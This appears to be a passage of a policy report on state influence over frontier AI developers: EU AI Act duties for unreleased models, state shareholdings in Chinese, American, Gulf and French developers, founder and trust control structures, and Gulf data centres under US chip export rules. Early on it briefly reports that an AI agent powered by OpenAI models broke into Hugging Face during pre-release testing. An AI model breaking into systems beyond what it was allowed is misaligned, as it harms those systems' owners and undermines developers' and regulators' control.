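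### Models that nobody has released

That question is the weakest point in the Commission's position. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Its duties fall on a "provider", which in practice means a company that places a model on the EU market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, concludes from these definitions that the safety duties may not apply to the models most likely to misbehave, those still being tested. Lawyers quoted in the Euronews report that Constantin summarises make the same objection about the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

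The Commission has several arguments that the Act covers a model before its release. The duty to notify applies to a company that knows it is developing a powerful model, which would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model's life from its first large training run and include the developer's later work on it, before or after release. On this view, a company that puts a model on the market is also responsible for how it managed the risks before release. People familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

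Whether the Act's duties applied depends largely on which models were involved. Soares reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent that broke into Hugging Face. If a company was testing a version of something already on sale in Europe, the Commission has a good argument that the duties applied. If the model never reached the market, the wording of the Act favours the company, and guidelines do not bind the courts. Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to say which model versions are available in the EU.

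The gap is wider for a company that never intends to release a model. The Act's preamble suggests that a developer's purely internal use does not count as placing a model on the market, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. If a company used its strongest model only for its own research and sold weaker ones in Europe, the strongest might fall outside the Act altogether. Some American states have tried to cover models before release. Huxiu notes that California counts later retraining towards its computing threshold and that Illinois's AI safety law lists development among its triggers, although the main disclosure duties in both states depend on deployment.

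On 9 October Virkkunen said that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control the same day, according to the European Commission. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies would have strong reasons to contest its reading of the law, and the EU courts could eventually settle the question.

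The Act's exemption for systems supplied solely for military or national security purposes is clearer, and would keep the Commission out of a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. A general model sold to the public remains covered even if an army also uses it, but a special version such as Claude Gov would probably be exempt.

### How firm the rules are

The AI Omnibus shows that the EU will postpone AI rules when companies and governments push. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, partly because technical standards were not ready. It delayed the main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. It did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the date of 2 August 2026. It also expanded the AI Office's role by putting it in charge of AI systems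 whose provider also makes the underlying model.

A developer could draw two conclusions from this. One is that the rules that matter most to frontier companies are worth taking seriously, because they held under pressure. The other is that legal deadlines can move. The EU had written the high-risk dates into law as firmly as any others, and companies that prepared for them early gained little. A company that expects further delays will think any future penalty less likely and spend less on compliance.

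The United States has pressed the EU over its digital laws in general. After the Google fine in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reports. The Next Web reports that he also threatened "substantial" tariffs. The AI Office still sent its first requests a few weeks later. Those requests carried little risk for the EU, and a large fine or a ban on an American model would test its resolve much more. According to Uuk's summary, the *New York Times* reported in late September that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the other commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, because of what it might cost if other countries did not follow.

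Europe's dependence on American developers makes the market ban harder to use. Mistral is the EU's only major frontier developer, so withdrawing a leading American model would hurt the European firms that rely on it, and they would complain to their governments. A company could also withdraw voluntarily, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU over unclear rules. But American developers also depend on the EU, which is one of their largest markets, and Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Code instead of threatening to leave.

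American law could also obstruct an inspection. The Commerce Department's June order cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and AI Office evaluators are mostly foreign nationals. If the department issued a similar order while the Commission was demanding a model's weights, the developer could not obey both governments. The AI Act makes no exception for such a conflict. The developer would probably obey the US government, which can do it more harm, and offer the Commission a more limited form of testing.

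The AI Office may lack the staff for a full inspection. A Commission official told Soares that the office has 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Evaluating one frontier model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks could occupy much of the current safety team for weeks, and several companies each release new models every few months.

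Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told Soares that the office should therefore concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The office's August requests partly followed that approach, since only some of those developers received the safety questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in close contact with others. According to Uuk, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's methods were unsuited to such fast changes.

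The dialogues are a reasonable use of a small staff, since companies know their models better than officials do and will reveal more if they cooperate. But the public has little evidence of whether the dialogues change anything, because neither side publishes the discussions. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would put the Commission's claims on record and force it to defend them, but would also take staff away from supervising newer models.

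## State shareholdings and sovereign investment

A government can also buy shares in an AI company, which gives it whatever rights those shares carry. State investors hold shares in most of the leading developers or their subsidiaries, but few have any say over how the company is run.

### What a share gives its owner

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, so an owner of more than half the votes can usually decide who runs the company. Smaller owners can sometimes block decisions. In China, for example, a change to a company's charter needs two thirds of the votes, so anyone with more than a third can block it. An investor with a few percent has to negotiate for further rights, such as a board seat, a veto over specific decisions or regular reports. Any large investor can also threaten to sell its shares or skip the next funding round.

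A passive stake brings its owner a financial return and perhaps a few votes. Norway's state oil fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, is the best-known passive state investor. A controlling stake lets its owner choose the management. Controlling stakes are usually larger, but a golden share gives the owner of a very small stake a board seat or a veto.

The board seat is the most useful of these rights for safety commitments. A state's representative on a board that oversees release decisions, as OpenAI's does, could see test results before any regulator and argue for or against releasing the model. A passive investor usually learns about the model when the public does.

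### China's one-percent stakes

The best-known Chinese golden share is in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the developer of the Doubao chatbot. In April 2021 a state-controlled company took 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the subsidiary that holds licences for the group's main Chinese apps. The buyer's backers include the state broadcaster and a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration and the finance ministry. It reportedly paid about 2 million yuan ($300,000), which would value the whole subsidiary at just $30 million and makes sense only as payment for the rights attached to the share.

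The state investor appoints one of the three directors of ByteDance's subsidiary, and chose Wu Shugang, a former Cyberspace Administration official. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2023 that the subsidiary's charter gives Wu a say over strategy, investment, mergers and the choice and pay of senior executives, and a role in controlling content. ByteDance says the stake relates to Chinese licensing rules for news and video and has no effect on its business abroad.

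Weibo, a social network, has described similar rights in its filings to American investors. A state fund bought 1% of a Weibo subsidiary in 2020 and appoints one of the subsidiary's three directors, who can veto certain decisions about content and some future fundraising.

In January 2023, an arm of the same state internet fund took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, a subsidiary in Alibaba's media and entertainment business. Company records showed a new director with the same name as a Cyberspace Administration official. A director of this subsidiary has no formal vote on new releases of Alibaba's Qwen models, because Alibaba Cloud, a separate part of the group, develops them.

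There is no public record of a state director at ByteDance or Alibaba blocking or forcing a decision about a model's safety. The directors may have had more influence in private, since executives know the state appointed them and may avoid proposals the directors would oppose. But the state has a stronger power over both companies through the Cyberspace Administration, which approves their chatbots. The golden share mainly gives officials earlier information and a way to object without issuing a public order.

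The Communist Party also has influence in companies through its own organisations inside them. Its constitution requires a Party organisation wherever three or more full members work, and the Company Law obliges companies to provide the conditions for the organisation's activities. In state-owned companies the Party organisation discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In private companies it has no such legal right, so its influence depends on who leads it and how much management wants to please the authorities.

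The Party's influence over a company can grow without state shareholding. In April 2018, three years before the state owned any shares, regulators shut down ByteDance's joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi. In a public apology, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, promised to strengthen Party work inside the company and to raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

State money is more common in the newer developers, usually without a golden share. In March 2025 Zhipu, now Z.ai, raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included funds of the city of Hangzhou, then 500 million from a state company in Zhuhai and 300 million from a state fund in Chengdu. Cities usually want offices, jobs and local AI projects in return, which pushes a developer to grow and sell rather than hold a model back. In January 2025 two state-backed investors set up a national AI fund of about 60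 billion yuan ($8 billion). Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave it another source of capital. DeepSeek grew on money from its founder's hedge fund, so the state had to influence it by other means.

### Gulf money in American developers

The Gulf states have put far more money into AI developers than China's golden-share fund has, but have received fewer rights. Abu Dhabi invests mainly through MGX, a technology fund that G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala founded in 2024. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and its chair is Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser. Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) dates its first investment in Anthropic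 to September 2025, when the company named it a "significant" investor.

The table lists the main funding rounds. The fourth column shows the combined share of the company that investors bought in each round, calculated as the money raised divided by the company's valuation after the round.

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Share sold to all investors | Gulf investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | 4.2% | MGX |
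| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | QIA |
| xAI, early 2026 | $20 billion | About $230 billion | 8.7% | Humain, MGX |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | MGX, QIA |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | MGX, QIA |

The reporter Darasha confirms that QIA took part in all three Anthropic rounds, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) names MGX as a co-leader of the February round. Neither fund has published how much it paid. Since dozens of investors took part, each fund's stake from any one round is probably well below the percentage in the table.

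Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, disclosed that it put $3 billion into an xAI funding round, which bought it about 1.3% of the company, according to Hancock's *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (2026). Humain called itself a "significant minority shareholder" in a press release carried by Zawya. SpaceX then bought xAI in a deal that reportedly valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so Humain's 1.3% of xAI became about 0.26% of the combined company.

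No Gulf fund is known to have a board seat at any of the three developers, and any votes the funds have could not elect a director against the wishes of those who control the company. Anthropic's founders and a trust choose its directors between them, a foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Elon Musk has most of the votes at SpaceX.

American law is another reason for the funds to remain passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases on national security grounds, can examine even a small foreign stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat or board observer, access to non-public technical information, or a part in decisions about the technology. A fund that wants a quick deal avoids asking for these rights. MGX accepts a more active role where the politics allow it. It owns 15%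 of the joint venture that took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, and one of its executives sits on the venture's board.

### Amodei's memo

Anthropic was once reluctant to have Gulf states as investors. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, the company ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, CNBC reported. A company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala still bought about $500 million of non-voting shares.

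Dario Amodei explained the change of course in a July 2025 message to staff that *WIRED* obtained. He wrote that the investment would probably enrich "dictators" and that he was not thrilled about it, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for running a business. He thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it.

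Amodei also said that a passive fund has "some soft power" if it might invest again, because the company will not want to disappoint it. He proposed taking purely financial investment and refusing if the investors asked for more, such as data centres in the region. A counterargument is that a small stake without votes gives an investor little influence. Amodei had an interest in defending the plan, since he had to persuade employees who disliked it, but here he was conceding a weakness in his own position.

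A company has reason to yield to an investor's threat when p × L × (1 − r) > V, where p is the probability it assigns to the threat being carried out, L is the money it would lose, r is the share other investors would replace, and V is the value it places on refusing. Suppose a fund that normally invests $5 billion in each round threatens to skip the next one unless the company drops a safety commitment. If the company fully believes the threat and other investors would supply 90% of the missing money, it is short only $0.5 billion. In a market panic, it might find no replacement and be short the full $5 billion. A passive investor's influence therefore depends mostly on how much others are willing to invest, which can change quickly.

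Anthropic currently has plenty of investors to turn to besides states. In its initial public offering (IPO), it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion, more than in any of its private rounds (Anthropic, 2026). AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. Even before the offering, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so Anthropic may need outside money again if its revenue disappoints.

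MGX's stakes in three rivals weaken its threats further, because publicly punishing one of them would reduce the value of its own shares. Semafor reports that MGX's investment chief sees the three as different businesses, with OpenAI strongest among consumers, Anthropic among companies and xAI in robotics. Hosting the data centres that American developers need gives the Gulf states a better way to pressure them.

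Saudi Arabia owns its main AI company, Humain, through two state-controlled bodies. The sovereign fund has 51%, and the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of the other 49% on 1 November 2026, according to *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026). The government could change Humain's management or safety policy without consulting any outside shareholder.

One of the outside shareholders in Abu Dhabi's G42, Microsoft, has been a channel for American influence. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the two companies signed an agreement on security and responsible AI that they had developed with the American and Emirati governments. Under pressure from Washington, G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Few other shareholdings have come with binding promises about how a company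 would develop and protect AI, and in this case the investor was a foreign company.

### The American government as shareholder

In August 2025, the US government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that Congress had already approved for chip factories and secure military production. Under the contract, the government has no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can also buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, which discourages Intel from selling them.

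A golden share gave Washington much more power over US Steel. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, President Trump obtained one special share with a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing plants. That September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned US Steel that Trump would veto its plan to halt production at a mill in Illinois. The company then dropped the plan. Depending on its terms, a similar share in an AI developer could let a president stop the release of a dangerous model, or stop the company from withdrawing a model from the military.

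On 5 June 2026, Trump said the US government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, usually one of his strongest opponents, wanted to go further. A February 2025 order had already called for a plan for a national sovereign wealth fund that could hold such shares. However, WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that officials had not settled the size of a stake or the legal means of taking one.

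OpenAI's proposal became more concrete in early July, when the *Financial Times* reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values that stake at $42.6 billion. Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same share to a public fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Ground News' *OpenAI May Give Trump Administration 5% Stake in 2026* says the plan might need approval from Congress. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). As far as public reports show, the government had not acquired shares in any frontier developer by early December.

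Altman presented the plan as a way to share the gains from AI with the public. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentioned other possible motives, such as winning Trump's favour or government contracts. The talks became public days after the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and this timing encouraged suspicion.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in whether it restricts the company's models. If a two-month delay lowered OpenAI's value by 2%, a 5% owner would lose about $0.85 billion. That is small for a federal budget, but it could matter more to officials who run the fund, or to a president who wants to announce a dividend. If the government owned shares in OpenAI alone, it would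 also have a reason to be stricter with its rivals. Altman's idea of equal contributions from AI companies would remove that bias but leave the government with an interest in the whole industry's growth.

### Public money in Mistral

The French state owns shares in Mistral through Bpifrance, its public investment bank, which has not published the size of its stake. Bpifrance took part in Mistral's September 2025 funding round, which raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion of that, becoming the largest shareholder with about 11% and gaining a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. ASML is a private-sector company, but European governments welcomed the deal as a way to keep Mistral in European hands.

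Bpifrance has no published veto over Mistral's decisions, but France can prevent a foreign takeover without one. Under French foreign investment rules, the economy ministry can block a non-European buyer from taking control of a French company that works on sensitive technology, including AI, or set conditions on the purchase. These conditions could in principle cover safety, but their legal purpose is to protect public order, security and defence.

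EU law makes it harder for a member state to copy the Chinese golden share. In June 2002 the Court of Justice struck down a French golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because the government could veto share purchases without precise criteria that investors could know in advance. On the same day it upheld Belgian golden shares in energy companies because the government's veto was narrow, had strict deadlines and was open to court review. Under these rulings, a French golden share in Mistral might be lawful if it allowed a veto only over the release of a model above a defined risk threshold, but a general right to direct the company probably would not be.

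### Who can outvote a state investor

No state shareholder is publicly known to have changed a frontier developer's safety decision. Such influence would be hard to see from outside, because boards do not publish their minutes and funds can make requests privately. Still, the corporate structures of the leading American developers would make it difficult for any outside shareholder to force a change.

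Anthropic has five classes of shares. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed before its IPO, states that ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each and Class N shares carry none. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Amazon and Google among the Class N holders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board through a Class T share. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares exist. A sovereign fund that bought every Class A share could therefore still lose a general vote if the founders agreed among themselves.

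If the founders do not agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so ordinary shareholders, including any state funds among them, would decide the outcome. The share also disappears if the number of founders still at the company stays below three for 90 days. The trust would go on electing most directors, but Mowshowitz notes that for now the founders and employees together can overrule it. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy and act mainly by choosing directors.

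Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026). AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) puts Musk's share of the votes after the listing at more than 82%. Neither Humain nor a shareholder who wants stricter safety rules can outvote him. A government that wants to influence xAI has to persuade or pressure Musk, who also depends on it for rocket contracts.

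These structures protect the people in charge, who may themselves weaken a commitment. Anthropic's trust was already in place in February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause. The structures also offer no protection against the powers described in earlier sections, since a regulator or defence ministry does not need shareholder votes to use them.

OpenAI's structure is unusual because two American states helped design it. In October 2025, the company completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation and gave Microsoft a 27% stake (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept about 26% and the power to appoint the corporation's directors. Because OpenAI began as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the restructuring, and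 they used that power to obtain safety conditions. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Neither state owns shares in OpenAI, but both obtained more formal protection for its safety decisions than any state investor is known to have won from a frontier developer.

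## Chips and data centres in the Gulf

Gulf funds get few rights with their shares in American developers. A data centre gives the host state a more direct hold, because it stands on land the state controls and draws power from the state's grid. The Gulf's main attraction is speed. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that before the Iran war the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre, slightly less than the usual two years in the United States. According to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, the campus planned near Abu Dhabi could consume power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

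The Gulf states cannot supply their own advanced AI chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design most of those sold outside China, and US export rules apply to these chips wherever they go. A large data centre in the Gulf therefore needs the consent of both the US and the host government.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Some of the American conditions on Gulf chips grew out of the assurance agreement that came with Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) reports that G42 removed Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, and that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 uses its technology. G42 also began selling its stakes in Chinese companies in exchange for assured access to American technology, according to Fortune (2024).

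Microsoft and G42 have not published their agreement. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts. Few promises by Gulf state companies can be enforced by an outside party in this way. But Microsoft is G42's business partner, with a $15.2 billion investment programme in the UAE, and a public quarrel would cost it money. Microsoft's main reason to enforce the agreement strictly is that its own chip licences depend on the US government's trust.

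In December 2024 Axios reported that the US government had cleared advanced chips for a site that Microsoft operates in the UAE. According to Reuters, the licence required Microsoft to bar from the site anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. Microsoft says that its early licences let it assemble the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country, and that a September 2025 licence allowed 60,400 more. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a CSIS report by four American scholars who visited in late 2024, describes the UAE as a test case for dealing with countries that want good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

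### A chip licence from application to shipment

G42 found it harder to get chips of its own. The exporter, such as a server maker, applies to BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, and names the buyer and everyone who will use the chips. BIS estimates in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) that an application takes about half an hour to fill in. The departments of State, Defense and Energy can then review it and ask for conditions. A 1995 executive order allows 90 days for a decision or a referral to the President, not counting time spent waiting for more information or for assurances from a foreign government.

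Political approval for G42's chips took much longer than 90 days. In May 2025, the UAE and the United States signed a framework agreement that permitted up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, mostly for American companies in the UAE. G42 had sought 100,000 a year for itself. In October, Washington cleared chips for American companies such as Oracle but not for G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. By then, the UAE had agreed to invest in the United States in return. In November, the Commerce Department authorised chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for G42 and the same for Saudi Arabia's Humain, according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. By July 2026, only a first batch had reached G42, according to Just Security.

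The approval came with conditions on security and reporting. G42 had to run the chips inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it describes as physical and software access controls with screened staff, continuous logs and separation between users. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, which total $1.4 trillion. The pledges include a promise to match the Emirati build-out with investment in American data centres. The UAE reaffirmed that promise in July, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

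In February 2026 G42 offered to let American officials see where its chips are and who uses them, through a "common operating picture" with cryptographic tracking. Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency", The National (2026) reported. It is unclear how much of the system exists. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the tracking as already running, but G42's own announcement described only an intention. The State Department said that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" it, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

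### Licence-free until April 2027

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into an export category that includes many American allies, citing the UAE's support in the Iran war. The department also waived chip licence requirements for the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries. The eight are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, but not Anthropic. Any other company in the UAE still needs a licence unless it is added to the list of exempt recipients. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days on a request to join the list, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

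Just Security describes G42's new access as near-unfettered and says Washington got little in return. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* interprets the change more narrowly than the press did. That reading is right about the scope, since a licence is still required by default. Just Security's criticism is stronger on G42. The conditions on G42's earlier chips were terms of its licences, so they don't apply to its new chips, and Washington has to rely more on what G42 volunteers.

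G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027, and G42 and Core42 must apply for approval again if they have not become American companies by then. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The condition for yielding, p × L × (1 − r) > V, helps explain why an Emirati national champion would consider this. G42 has good reason to think Washington would cut it off. It can expect to recover little of the loss, because courts seldom review export decisions and it gave up its main alternative when it removed Huawei.

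Democrats in Congress suspect that money influenced the approvals. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture, months before the first approval. Helberg rejected the suggestion and said the United States wants to export chips anyway. Nobody has made a finding of misconduct, but the purchase gives a new Congress a reason to reopen the approvals.

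The July change also made it possible for Chinese companies to rent American chips in the UAE over the internet, because the limits on remote access had been licence conditions too. BIS closed much of that gap on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a popular model from 2022. The July exemption does not override restrictions based on how a buyer uses the chips, so the new limit should apply to G42 as well. The limit also covers chips already in place if their owner later starts serving Chinese customers. Data centres that were already serving them above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain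 a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency's own rule. Gulf buyers therefore have to watch several American offices that may disagree.

### Stargate UAE and Humain's sites

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus in Abu Dhabi with a first phase of 1 GW. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster. G42 is building it for OpenAI, according to the company's press release *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* (AAP), and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported on 8 December that the first two buildings, totalling 200 MW, were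 complete.

Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, plans more than 6 GW of data-centre capacity in the kingdom. In November 2025, Humain and xAI announced a 500 MW site. The Saudi business daily *Al-Eqtisadiah* (2026) reported in September that Humain wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, and that the company says its plans are on schedule.

| | Stargate UAE | Humain |
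|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 1 GW, within a 5 GW campus | More than 6 GW at several sites |
| Known progress | Two buildings for 200 MW complete | Some chips delivered since December 2025; working capacity unpublished |
| Builder | G42 | Humain |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Humain at its own sites; terms for tenants unpublished |
| American permission for chips | Exempt from licences for OpenAI, Oracle and, until April 2027, G42 | Licence required |

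Just Security calculates that 35,000 of Nvidia's latest processors fill about 100 MW. At that rate, Stargate UAE's first two buildings need about 70,000 chips and the full 5 GW campus needs 1.75 million, which would take three and a half years to supply at 500,000 a year. Humain's 6 GW would need 2.1 million. In a 2025 press release, Humain spoke of 600,000 over three years, which would fill about 1.7 GW. Washington has approved 35,000, so most of the announced capacity depends on permissions that Humain does not yet have.

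### What the war changed

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and data centres became targets within days. Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and that a strike nearby had damaged one in Bahrain. It advised customers to move their work to other regions. Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March and that Iranian missiles had hit its sites in Bahrain again after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also released a video threatening Stargate UAE.

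Construction in Abu Dhabi continued, with extra protection for workers at the height of the fighting, according to *Al-Eqtisadiah*. But six people familiar with the plan told Reuters that the UAE was rethinking how and where to build critical infrastructure (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller, hardened sites will replace the single ten-square-mile campus. This limits the damage one missile can do, but gives a developer more buildings to guard against theft of its models.

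The war also made hosting more expensive. Just Security modelled a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. Under those assumptions, which its analysts consider fairly conservative, a data centre in the UAE would earn less than one in the United States. On a $30 billion project such as Stargate UAE, the insurance alone would cost $150 million a year. This weakens the UAE's position, because a tenant with a cheaper site at home has less to lose by leaving.

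### If the host and a tenant fall out

A Gulf government in a dispute with a tenant could cut the electricity, refuse visas to engineers, withdraw permits or send police to the site. It could do any of these within a day, and local courts are unlikely to stop the ruler. A tenant could seek damages through arbitration if its contract allows, but the Stargate contracts are not public. A US investment treaty lets American companies bring claims against Bahrain's government, but the US has no such treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

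The threat is weaker when the tenant has more computing capacity elsewhere. OpenAI said it had about 1.9 GW in 2025, so losing 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would have cut its capacity by about a tenth. That would be painful, but probably not enough to make it drop a safety commitment it cared about. The loss would matter more if the site reached 1 GW, or if a chip shortage left no spare capacity in other countries. No Gulf host is publicly known to have demanded that a tenant weaken a safeguard or to have required it to keep one.

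A host government that seized a data centre would get the machines but not necessarily the models. The operator could delete its model weights remotely, or encrypt them and keep the keys abroad, if it acted before losing the connection. The chips would keep working for a while without American repairs and updates. The July exemption makes a seizure legally easier because it lets Emirati government agencies receive chips without a licence, even from another user inside the country. Before the exemption, a ministry that took over OpenAI's chips would have broken the licence rule, but under the exemption's wording it might not.

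Washington's ability to retaliate would deter a seizure more than any licence rule would. Washington could stop new chips for the whole country, drop G42 from the list of approved buyers, or blacklist the company. It can also put pressure on the tenant. Nvidia says its chips contain no remote kill switch, so Washington cannot turn a site off directly, but OpenAI and Oracle are American companies and would have to obey an order to shut it down. An order like June's against Anthropic's foreign users would leave a Gulf site with few people it could legally serve.

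Washington could also use this power to protect a safety commitment. Developers promise to guard their model weights against theft, and the access controls in G42's licence conditions served the same purpose. Since July, however, developers that put their weights in the Gulf have had to rely more on their own contracts and on G42's voluntary monitoring. The November rule formally removed the Biden administration's separate export category for model weights, so moving a closed model to Abu Dhabi needs no specific licence unless Commerce demands one.

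### Gulf developers and their safety promises

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025. The Technology Innovation Institute, the other Gulf signatory of the Seoul commitments, is not known to have published one.

G42's framework starts with two dangers, biological threats and offensive hacking. It sets four levels of protection for deploying a model and four for keeping it secure. If G42 cannot reach the security level a model needs, it must pause development of the model's capabilities. This is a firmer promise than Anthropic now makes. A board of four executives, including the general counsel and the chief responsible AI officer, oversees the framework.

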